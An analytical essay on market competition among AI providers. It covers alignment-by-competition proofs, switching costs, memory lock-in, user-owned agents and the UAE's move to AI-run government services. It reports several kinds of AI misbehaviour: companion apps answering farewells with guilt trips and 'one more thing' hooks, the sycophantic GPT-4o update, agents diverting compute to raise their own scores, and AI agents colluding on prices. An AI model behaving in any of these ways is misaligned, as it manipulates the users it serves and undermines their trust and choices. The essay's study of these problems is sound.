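A member who wants an AI adviser to compare institutions usually has to get one from a company with its own interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved that, under certain conditions, several biased advisers competing to influence one person can serve that person about as well as a single adviser whose goals match theirs exactly. The proof, which first appeared in September 2025, is the strongest formal case for competition among AI providers.

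### Two biased advisers

Collina and colleagues imagine a doctor who consults medical AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to do well but also wants to sell its own drug. In an example with invented numbers, every patient needs either drug A or drug B, and the doctor scores 10 for prescribing the right one and 4 for the wrong one. Each company gets the doctor's score, plus 4 if the doctor prescribes its drug and minus 4 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

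| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Company A | Company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 14 | 6 | 10 |
| A | B | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| B | A | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| B | B | 10 | 6 | 14 | 10 |

Neither company is a safe adviser. When a patient needs drug B, company A still scores higher if the doctor prescribes drug A (8 rather than 6), and company B has the opposite bias. But the two biases cancel, so the average of the companies' scores equals the doctor's score in every row.

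The convex hull of a set of utility functions is the set of all their weighted averages, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1. With two functions it is like the line between two points, and with three it is like a filled triangle. The proof assumes that the user's utility lies in or near the convex hull of the providers' utilities. In symbols, for every action a and every state of the world y,

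|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

where u is the user's utility, U₁ to U_k are the utilities of the k providers, the w's are the weights, c is a constant and ε is the largest mismatch. In the example, both weights are one half and ε is 0. An extra provider can only enlarge the hull, so the condition gets easier to meet as the market becomes more varied.

### Why one company tells the truth

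In the model, providers know things that the user does not. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will reply at any point in a conversation, much as a company fixes an AI's weights before release. The user learns these rules, talks to the AIs, and takes the best action given what their answers imply. The providers are in equilibrium when none could do better by changing only its own rule.

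Suppose 60 per cent of patients need drug A and only the models can identify them. If neither model reveals anything, the doctor prescribes drug A to everyone.

| Average score per patient | Doctor | Company A | Company B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models reveal nothing | 7.6 | 11.6 | 3.6 | 15.2 |
| At least one reveals the right drug | 10 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 20 |

Company A prefers silence, but company B gains 5.6 by speaking, so silence is not an equilibrium. The companies' scores always add up to twice the doctor's, so whenever honesty helps the doctor, it also raises the companies' total, and at least one of them must gain. It doesn't matter which company speaks, because the doctor acts on the same information either way.

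The general proof replaces the simple total with the weighted one. The mismatch ε can enter twice, once at the equilibrium and once at the honest alternative, so in every equilibrium the user gets at least

U* − 2ε

where U* is what the user would get from one perfectly aligned adviser. This first theorem applies when such an adviser could lead the user to the best action, given everything the user and the providers know between them.

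Hearing from both sides is not enough if each side ignores the other, as Collina and colleagues illustrate with the example of a trial. A judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions, the defence lawyer wants acquittals, and their scores add up to the judge's. A prosecutor who ignores the defence says nothing, because an uninformed judge convicts everyone. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor calls half of the guilty defendants innocent, the most the lawyer can include with the judge still acquitting everyone the lawyer calls innocent. The judge then averages 5/3, the same as for convicting everyone, compared with 2 under full information.

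### What the user has to be able to do

The first theorem makes strong assumptions about the user, who must know how every model behaves and draw the right conclusions from its output. A second theorem covers a simpler user, who honestly reports at each round how good every action looks and then usually picks the one that looks best. This theorem requires the user's and the providers' information to overlap, so that each is less useful to someone who already has the other.

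This guarantee includes further losses that shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. Even with two possible actions and no mismatch, the formula guarantees a result within 0.1 of the best, on a scale from 0 to 1, only after more than 10²² rounds. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A third theorem is closer to how people and employers buy AI. The user tests every provider, picks the one that would serve them best on average and consults only that one. The bound U* − 2ε then holds without any assumption about who knows what. The guarantee covers users who rely on a single provider if they compared all of them first, but not someone who uses whatever assistant is already on their phone.

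Comparing providers may be the hardest part. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that can exaggerate how well their products suit a user, who learns the actual fit only after choosing one. If users keep no record of past exaggeration, the model has an equilibrium in which every platform makes the highest possible claim and users in effect choose at random.

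In simulations, users whose assistant kept such a record were worse off on average after 64 rounds than on their original platform. After 4,096 rounds, they were better off by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third were still worse off. In markets built from Amazon product data, the average gain over the original platform was not distinguishable from zero.

The number of rounds needed to guarantee a gain also grows in proportion to the number of providers. So adding providers makes the convex-hull condition easier to meet but makes it harder for users to find out which provider is best.

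### Tests with language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether mixtures of imperfect models can match a person better than any single model does. They had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, then rate them again under 100 reworded instructions, which stood in for 100 providers. They repeated the test on films, with average human ratings as the target. The best weighted average of all 100 sets of ratings had about 52 per cent less error than the best single set on ethics and about 71 per cent less on films. A simple average did worse than the best single set on films, so the weights matter, though the theorem holds even if nobody knows them.

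The researchers also used OpinionQA, a set of American survey answers from people and nine language models. Mixtures of the models again matched individual people better than any one model did.

These results make the condition more plausible, but they are a weak test of it. They measure average error, whereas ε is the largest error over all actions and states. In the ethics test, the same model played both the person and the providers, so a bias in that model could not show up as a mismatch. Rewording an instruction also produces fairly random errors, whereas a commercial interest would produce systematic ones.

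Even random errors may cancel only in a large market. Collina and colleagues give a formula for how many providers are enough when each aims at the user's utility and errs independently. For ten actions, ten states, a mismatch of at most 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 415 providers. A well-chosen mixture could require far fewer, but only a handful of companies make leading models.

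They also simulated the game in which the user picks one of up to six providers. The user's utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. Adding a second provider usually brought a large improvement. The conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the convex-hull condition fails.

### Many users with different aims

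The original proof covers one user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, a follow-up by Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), covers users who differ and who each choose one provider.

The weak market condition requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility to be close to a non-negative mixture of the providers' parts for that user. The strong condition requires every relevant provider's payoff to be close to a non-negative mixture of users' utilities. A provider may then care more about some users than others, but it can have almost no aims of its own, which would rule out most drug companies.

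If providers can treat each user differently, the weak condition is enough for every user to get nearly the benchmark utility in every equilibrium. A provider that sees a badly served user can offer that user something better without changing what it tells anyone else.

If each provider must offer everyone the same model, the weak condition is not enough. In the paper's counterexample, each of two providers would like to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other uninformed. Both providers therefore reveal nothing, and both users suffer. The strong condition prevents this, for example when providers can reveal everything they know. New users can also harm existing users when everyone gets the same model. In one example, a second user's arrival cuts the first user's expected utility from 1 to 2/3, whereas with personalised models existing users keep their guarantees.

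The benchmark includes only information that all the relevant providers share. An institution that advises its own members may know things about itself that no rival knows, and the theorem does not guarantee that it will reveal them.

On OpinionQA, with demographic groups as users, the error under the strong condition was about 30 to 40 per cent larger than under the weak one. The strong guarantee also multiplies that error by a factor that depends on how well some provider covers each group. When the researchers grouped people by political ideology, the factor for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 with the best single provider to over 10,000 with the worst. Adding one or two providers cut this factor by orders of magnitude.

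### When every provider wants the same thing

Biases can cancel only if they point in different directions. Neither paper works through a market where they all point the same way, but changing the doctor's example slightly shows what can happen. In the new version, patients take drug A for years and drug B for a short course. Both companies sell both drugs and earn more from long treatment, so both have the scores that company A had in the original example.

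| Average score per patient | Doctor | Each company |
|---|---|---|
| Both models reveal nothing | 7.6 | 11.6 |
| At least one reveals the right drug | 10 | 10.8 |

Now neither company gains by speaking, so silence is an equilibrium, and 40 per cent of patients take a drug for years when they needed a short course. Honesty is also an equilibrium, because a company can't hide what its rival reveals, but both companies would prefer silence. The same function describes both companies' interests, so every weighted average of the two is that function, and none matches the doctor's interest. The smallest possible ε is 4, so the theorem guarantees only 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than the worst score the doctor can get. Adding ten more companies with the same interest would not change any of these results.

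AI assistants could have this problem if every provider gains when people use its assistant for longer or depend on it more. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) cites work showing that maximising engagement can lead to very poor outcomes for users. The condition may also hold for one decision and fail for another. For example, two providers may have opposite interests in which phone a user buys, but both want the user to come back tomorrow.

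Prices can also restrain AI agents, but a shared risk weakens that restraint. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert computing power from their firm's work to tasks that only raise their own score. As useful work becomes scarcer, it becomes more valuable, which restrains the agents. This restraint weakens if diversion makes an economy-wide loss more likely, because such a loss reduces the return on useful work more than it reduces the agents' scores.

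Competition for customers could still overcome a shared bias. In both of Collina's papers, providers' payoffs depend on what users do, not on which provider they consult. Suppose the two drug companies also earn fees from doctors who choose their model, and split the doctors equally while both stay silent. A company that starts telling the truth loses 0.8 per patient but wins its rival's doctors. It will tell the truth if the extra fees come to more than 0.8 per patient. This works only if doctors can tell which model serves them better and can switch providers easily.

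The rival would then have to tell the truth as well. The companies would split the doctors as before, but each would earn 0.8 less than when both were silent, which would give them a reason to collude. Neither paper analyses collusion, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider changing its rule alone. Collusion is less of a threat in the original example, where the biases are opposite, because honesty gives the companies the highest total they can reach, so no agreement to hide the truth could benefit both. But if the biases cancel only with three companies and two of them act together, the hull shrinks and may no longer contain the user's utility.

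AI agents can learn to avoid competing on price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), firms earned well above the competitive profit in all 20 markets run by Claude agents and 18 of 20 run by Gemini agents, compared with 10 of 20 for DeepSeek and 6 of 20 for GPT. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that this collusion weakens or breaks down when agents differ in their data, algorithms or time horizons, or when there are many of them. A varied market may therefore help users both by enlarging the hull and by making collusion harder, although agreeing to withhold advice may be easier than agreeing on a price.

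Both papers also assume that the user's utility is fixed, so providers can change what users believe about the world but not what they want. Suppose a company could gradually persuade the doctor to value long treatment as much as it does. The doctor's utility would then match the company's, ε would be 0, and the theorem would guarantee the doctor the outcome that the company wanted from the start.

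## AI assistants that keep users and AI agents that help them leave

About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each month, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, and any of them could open a rival assistant within minutes. The market for assistants is the largest in which AI systems already compete for users. The company behind an assistant writes rules for its use, and the assistant applies them in each conversation, for example by refusing a request. Users choose their own assistant, unlike small shareholders or people born in a kibbutz, who don't choose their institution for themselves. They can judge many of the answers they get, but they seldom see what a rival would have answered. The provider collects fees from subscribers and data from all users.

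### A low price first and a high price later

Economists call the cost of moving from one seller to another a switching cost. As Klemperer (2005) explains in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, it arises whenever customers would have to repeat an investment they made with their current seller, such as learning to use a program. Sellers can then charge settled customers more, so they compete hard for new ones.

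A simple model from a survey by Farrell and Klemperer (2007) shows how switching costs affect prices. Suppose two identical assistants each cost $120 a year per user to run, and switching between them costs a user $60 in time and lost settings. In the second year, a provider can charge its existing users just under $180, because switching to a rival that charges $120 would cost them $180 in total. Each new user is therefore worth $60 in later profit, so providers competing for new users cut the first-year price to $60.

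| Situation | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving is free | $120 | $120 | $240 |
| Leaving costs $60 | $60 | $180 | $240 |
| Leaving costs $60, and half the discount goes on advertising | $90 | $180 | $270 |
| Leaving costs $150, and the price cannot go below zero | $0 | $270 | $270 |

In the second row, lock-in costs users nothing overall, because providers expect the later price rise and competition makes them give up the profit from it in advance. This is true whether or not newcomers expect the rise.

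Farrell and Klemperer also describe how this can fail. Providers may spend the later profit on marketing, which leaves users $30 worse off in the third row and providers no better off. In the fourth row, a full discount would mean paying each newcomer $30 to join. That would attract people who take the money and leave, so the provider lowers its price only to zero and keeps the $30. Providers of free assistants have no price left to cut, so they can only compete for newcomers by offering a better product.

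Newcomers who look ahead can undo this harm if a better provider is available. Suppose one provider makes a binding promise to let people leave freely and charges $120 a year. Newcomers who add up both years will choose its total of $240 over $270, but those who look only at the first year will choose the provider that charges $90 or nothing that year. If no provider makes such a promise, looking ahead helps little because every option costs $270 over the two years.

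Foresight can even weaken competition. *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs* (Klemperer 1987) shows that customers respond less to a popular firm's early discounts when they expect it to charge more later, which gives firms less reason to offer them. Providers can also keep the price the same and let the service get worse, which is harder to rule out in a contract. And unlike the kibbutz founders, who got insurance in return for an exit cost, users get nothing for the $60 here.

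### How often users leave

The broadest recent evidence comes from card payments. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in an October 2026 working paper (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). In April 2026, 2.9 per cent of American consumers in their baseline data paid for at least one of these companies' services. The card data cover 174 million consumers (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). After a year, 20 to 45 per cent of subscribers were still with their original provider (Kitson, 2026, *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%*).

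Some people who cancel go back to a free version or stop using AI rather than join a rival. Figures from the data company YipitData also suggest more loyalty. Of Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025, 80.4 per cent were still active six months later, compared with 72.5 per cent of those who paid for both. If the rate stayed constant, about 65 per cent of the ChatGPT-only group would still be active after a year. But this sample includes long-standing subscribers, and YipitData warns that its data may miss some cancellations.

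Many people use several assistants. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users in which ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent and Gemini for 25 per cent, but Claude handled a third of coding tasks. Someone who already uses two assistants can compare them directly and loses less by dropping one.

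Businesses have more to move when they switch, including connections to other software, access permissions and prompts tuned to one model. Even so, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites a start-up, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Taboga also estimates traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 62 per cent of its traffic in January 2026 and 23 per cent in July. But their traffic nearly tripled over those six months, so they lost share mainly because new demand went elsewhere. *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988) describes a similar pattern, in which a firm with locked-in customers typically concentrates on them and leaves new customers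 to its rival. Cheaper rivals would produce the same pattern without any lock-in.

On this evidence, leaving an AI assistant is still fairly easy. In the pricing example, a provider that keeps only 45 of every 100 newcomers expects $27 of later profit per newcomer instead of $60, so it has a strong reason to look for ways to keep more of them.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and some users say goodbye before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found an explicit farewell in 11 to 23 per cent of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations. The app can use a farewell to detect that a user is about to leave, and reply before they do.

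The researchers tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye. They counted 59 per cent of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57 per cent of Talkie's, 31 per cent of Replika's, 26.5 per cent of Character.ai's and 13.5 per cent of Chai's, an average of 37.4 per cent. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. Unlike the others, it sold no premium add-ons.

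The contrast with Flourish fits the idea that apps manipulate people when they earn money from people's attention, but one app is little evidence. The audit also can't show whether the companies designed these replies. On Character.ai, for example, users have created millions of characters, and a jealous character may cling to people because its creator wrote it that way.

In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

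| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
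| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the extra messages to curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight that evening.

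The replies that upset people most could drive users away from an app. But the "one more thing" reply kept people longest and did not measurably increase their intention to quit. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. If companies tested replies and kept those that lost the fewest users, they would probably drop the guilt trips and keep the "one more thing" reply, so competition would remove only the manipulation that users notice.

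Getting a user to stay in a chat for another minute is very different from getting them to renew a subscription for another year. The experiments also used an imaginary app and immediately measured whether people intended to quit, so they can't show whether resentment builds up over months of such replies.

### The update that flattered its users

Companies can also keep users by telling them what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

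OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In the last stage of training, several reward signals score a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

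The update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

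Nothing in this account suggests OpenAI set out to flatter people. Training rewarded responses that users approved of, and users in a trial approved of the result, much as the simulated audiences did in El and Zou's experiments. Any provider that chooses between versions by asking which users prefer could make the same mistake.

OpenAI says that early usage, internal signals and user feedback alerted it to the problem, and it mentions no wave of cancellations. In Hirschman's terms, voice seems to have mattered more than exit. The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for delaying a release, even when user tests look good. But the change in the assistant's behaviour was large and sudden. If an assistant became slightly more flattering with each update, users might never notice a difference to complain about.

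### What an assistant remembers

Unlike flattery or pressing users to stay when they say goodbye, memory makes the service better. An assistant that remembers a user's job, allergies and unfinished projects gives more useful answers. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that this knowledge will lock users in, because a rival without it can't serve them as well.

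As a rough illustration, if an assistant's memory is worth $20 a month to its user and a new assistant would take six months to learn as much at a steady pace, switching would cost the user $60. The loss would start at $20 a month and fall to zero over the six months. If the memory grows until it is worth $40 a month and would take a year to rebuild, the cost rises to $240. New users can hardly account for this cost when they join, because they don't know how much they will end up telling the assistant.

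An assistant's memory of a user improves its service but also makes leaving harder, much as a shared swimming pool does for members of a kibbutz. A user who stays for years may be getting excellent help, or may be putting up with mediocre help because a new assistant wouldn't know them as well. The provider's retention figures look the same in both cases.

Memory can also give a provider power over users who stay. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025), a theoretical paper, points out that a company can keep and search every conversation while the user forgets most of them. It describes a hypothetical dispute over a subscription change, in which the provider cites old conversations and the user has no comparable record. A provider with years of conversations could also work out which users are least likely to leave, and offer discounts only to the others.

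### Agents that shop around

AI can also make leaving easier. An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as searching websites, filling in forms or negotiating. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents and markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue that agents could greatly reduce transaction costs, meaning the effort of finding prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps to them.

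One of their examples is phone contracts. Many customers choose plans that don't suit how much they use their phones, and phone companies profit from these mistakes. An agent that knew a customer's usage could take away that profit by picking the right plan. It could compare far more offers than a person has time for, and would probably be harder to sway with uninformative advertising. Companies would then have more reason to improve their products, because better products would win them more customers.

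The same approach could work on subscriptions to AI assistants. An agent could check every month whether a rival offers better terms and, if so, move the user's files and cancel the old contract. If this cut the cost of leaving from $60 to $30 in the pricing example, the second-year price would fall from $180 to $150. The first-year price would rise from $60 to $90, because providers would earn less from each new user in the second year. Users would gain overall only where lock-in had been hurting them, as in the third row of the table.

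Agents would also end some bargains. If every user's agent switched providers each year to get the $60 introductory price, providers would lose $60 per user every year and would soon withdraw the offer. Everyone would then pay $120 a year, which is fairer to people who used to stay with one provider but worse for those who already shopped around.

Shahidi and colleagues expect other problems when everyone has an agent. If an agent can write a tailored job application for almost nothing, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick out the right candidate. Each applicant gains from using an agent, but the extra applications leave everyone else worse off. A town or clinic could face the same congestion if people can apply by giving an agent one instruction. It might respond with fees or other hurdles that also deter people without agents.

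Companies may also make their prices harder to compare. Large differences in the price of the same product persisted after the internet arrived, although many economists had expected it to nearly eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues think firms may respond to capable agents with more sophisticated obfuscation. An assistant's provider could, for example, replace a monthly price with credits that different tasks use up at different rates. Sellers that learn a buyer's preferences from the buyer's agent could also charge that buyer close to the most they would pay.

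AI agents reduce the effort of leaving much more than they reduce its other drawbacks. An agent could handle the forms for a family that moves to another town, but the family would still leave its friends behind.

### Whose agent it is

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between agents that people bring to a platform and "bowling-shoe" agents, which the platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent is convenient and may work better on that platform because it has access to more data and tools. But it may steer people towards the platform's own products or ignore what other platforms offer.

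An agent that favors its own provider is little help to someone deciding whether to leave. Suppose a provider earns $60 a year from each user. Honest advice that persuades a user to leave then costs the provider $60 a year. If its agent therefore always recommends staying, users learn nothing from the recommendation. The same agent may give excellent advice on phone plans, in which the provider has no stake, and users who come to trust that advice may also trust its advice about the provider. The problem would be worse with a city's own agent, because residents can't try out a rival city as easily as users can try another chatbot.

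Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would answer only to their users. These agents could run on a person's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that the user controls the agent and its data. They could watch for manipulation by platforms and switch to better services. Kapoor and colleagues call for public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, for open standards that let systems work together, and for regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

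Platforms have reasons to resist outside agents, and can slow them down or block them. Shahidi and colleagues warn that platforms might eventually require customers to use agents the platforms choose. Some limits are reasonable, because automated visits cost websites money and some agents are fraudulent. But an institution that accepts only its own agent controls the comparison with alternatives its members see.

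Most people will get their agent from a company rather than build one. Shahidi and colleagues expect that agents may be free and carry advertising, or come with a phone, so the company behind the agent would have interests of its own. If all such companies gain when people depend on their agents, competition may not remove the shared bias toward encouraging dependence. An agent that manages someone's shopping, travel and bills would also learn more about them than any single assistant does now, and could become the hardest service to leave. This is a good reason to let users hold the agent's memory themselves.

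### Moving a history to another assistant

Providers have started to help new users bring their memories from other assistants. Google introduced a tool for importing memories into Gemini in March 2026, according to MemoryPlugin's *How to Sync Memory Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, and More*, and Anthropic added one to Claude the same year. To move to Claude, a user copies a prompt into the old assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and then pastes the answer into Claude. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* calls this "a little copy/pasting". The tool transfers memories but not past conversations, and Anthropic labels it experimental.

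In *How I Switched from ChatGPT to Claude Without Losing Data*, the newsletter writer aiblewmymind found that most of the memories ChatGPT had saved were outdated or irrelevant, and that the accurate ones were only a fraction of what it had learned. This is one person's experience, but this way of moving data is weak because the old assistant decides what to write down, and neither the user nor the new assistant can easily tell what is missing.

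Even a partial transfer could greatly reduce the cost of switching. In the earlier example, a new assistant took six months to rebuild a memory worth $20 a month, at a cost of $60. If half of that value moves with the user, the new assistant starts $10 a month behind and catches up in three months, so the cost falls to $15. This probably overstates the benefit of the tools, because facts that are easy to export, such as a user's job or home town, are also quick to tell a new assistant. Things that take months to learn, such as how someone likes a draft edited, are harder to put into a list.

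The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to receive, in a machine-readable form, the personal data they have provided to a company. They can also ask the company to send the data directly to another company where this is technically feasible. European regulators interpret "provided" to include what people write and do, but not what the company infers from it. The right therefore covers a user's messages to an AI assistant, but it may not cover the assistant's conclusions about the user, which are much of what makes its memory valuable.

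Data portability can also help users who never leave. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that buys an AI system and can monitor it for harm. Monitoring takes effort, and evidence of harm is worth less to a customer who can't credibly threaten to switch vendors. Locked-in customers therefore monitor less, and the vendor does less to prevent harm because it is less likely to face penalties.

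| Setting in the model | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's prevention | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching cost, no outside audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Low switching cost, no outside audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Low switching cost and an outside audit | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

Burnat and Davidson chose these numbers to illustrate the model. In it, the chance of harm is 60 per cent without any prevention, and easier switching lowers it only to 27 per cent. They also prove that a strong enough right to independent audits works however hard it is to switch. An audit could therefore protect people whom portability doesn't help, such as a user whose assistant has learned things that no export file contains.

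## The United Arab Emirates and government by AI agents

Most people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are foreigners who came for work or business, cannot vote and are free to leave. The country is a federation of seven monarchies, the largest of which are Abu Dhabi and Dubai, and its federal government plans to use AI agents for half of its work. The UAE is probably the closest any state has come to an AI-governed institution that competes for members, although people still make its laws and most of its important decisions.

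### A two-year target

On 23 April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of federal sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes agents that carry out tasks and make decisions autonomously. The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the system, which gives them a reason to convert a bad service quickly whether or not the change improves it.

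In May the Cabinet chose the first services to convert and approved training for 80,000 employees, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. Middle East AI News reports that the government presented its first four working agents that month and in June gave 50 federal bodies 90 days to build their own. By September officials had surveyed services, set priorities and begun implementation.

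The Cabinet approved a full strategy only on 25 November, seven months into the two years. It also approved FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies will build and run their agents. Two days later the government named the first 17 technology companies to join the platform (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI leap*). None of these announcements gives the share of government work that agents already do.

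The target has also become vaguer. In April the government promised autonomous execution and decision-making. *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (Gulf News, 2026) describes the November strategy as aiming for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of operations, services and procedures. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*) that 50 per cent is achievable if it means AI-assisted services, but he expected fully autonomous decisions in complex areas to be much harder.

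Another November target is to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent. An office that already decides 95 per cent of cases correctly can't become 90 per cent more accurate, but it could cut its errors by 90 per cent, from 1 case in 20 to 1 in 200. Residents could check such a cut only if the government published its error rates.

From March 2027, people should be able to ask the UAE government's AI assistant, Mira, for help in their own language with residency, identity documents, passports, schooling and health care. Mira will work out which department is responsible and prepare the papers. People will be able to judge the assistant for themselves by using it. Saseendran (2026) reports in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* that the government wants all its services on Mira by the end of 2027.

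### What TAMM does unasked

Abu Dhabi's own government is further along. Its TAMM app offers more than 1,000 public services. Since October 2025, a feature called AutoGov has handled routine tasks for residents who opt in, such as renewing a licence, paying a bill or booking a routine health appointment, without waiting for a request. Rashid (2026), in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*, quotes an official as saying, "I don't ever have to think about my car registration ever again."

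TAMM also handles complaints. A resident can photograph a broken streetlight, and the app sends the picture to the right department. The department cannot close the request until the resident confirms the repair, according to *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026).

This is a good rule because an official can't clear a backlog by marking broken lights as fixed. It works because the resident can see whether the light is on. It would work less well for a refused permit, where the resident might never agree that the matter was closed. It also gives nobody a say in how many streetlights the city buys, and a department might repair whatever people photograph while neglecting the water pipes.

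Using AutoGov is voluntary, but patients have less choice about sharing their health records. Licensed clinics must normally join Malaffi, a shared records system that held 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025, and they can share records through it without a patient's written consent. AI uses such data to flag patients at risk of diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease, and a doctor decides what to do. Rashid found it unclear whether patients can refuse the AI analysis and still let doctors use their records for treatment.

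Abu Dhabi has announced a deal with OpenAI to cut government processing times from days to minutes, and it plans to count AI agents as part of its workforce (Essaid, 2026, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*). The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reports that it now also offers the system to other governments.

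So copying, one of Lewontin's conditions for selection, is already present. But foreign officials will choose what to copy, and they may care more about lower costs or central control than about the streetlight rule. Buying the software also doesn't give a government Abu Dhabi's need to attract skilled foreigners, which is one reason to keep the service good.

### Services, decisions and laws

AI in the UAE has advanced further in renewing car registrations than in deciding who gets a residence permit or writing the rules for permits. Renewing a registration is the simplest of these tasks and requires little judgement. Deciding who gets a permit requires more, and writing the rules affects everyone who applies.

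In May, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* described the government's aim as systems "capable of executing tasks and making decisions independently". The published plans do not specify which decisions agents may make alone or how a person can appeal to a human official. Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC told Computer Weekly that governments should sort decisions in advance into those AI can make alone, those a person must review and those people must make. Ranjan also warned of bias in a population with many languages and cultures.

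In September the Cabinet launched 32 AI advisers that assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of proposals and recommend action, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The Cabinet also approved an AI-supported system for issuing its decisions. Ministers remain responsible, but a minister with a hundred proposals to read may rely heavily on the AI's recommendations.

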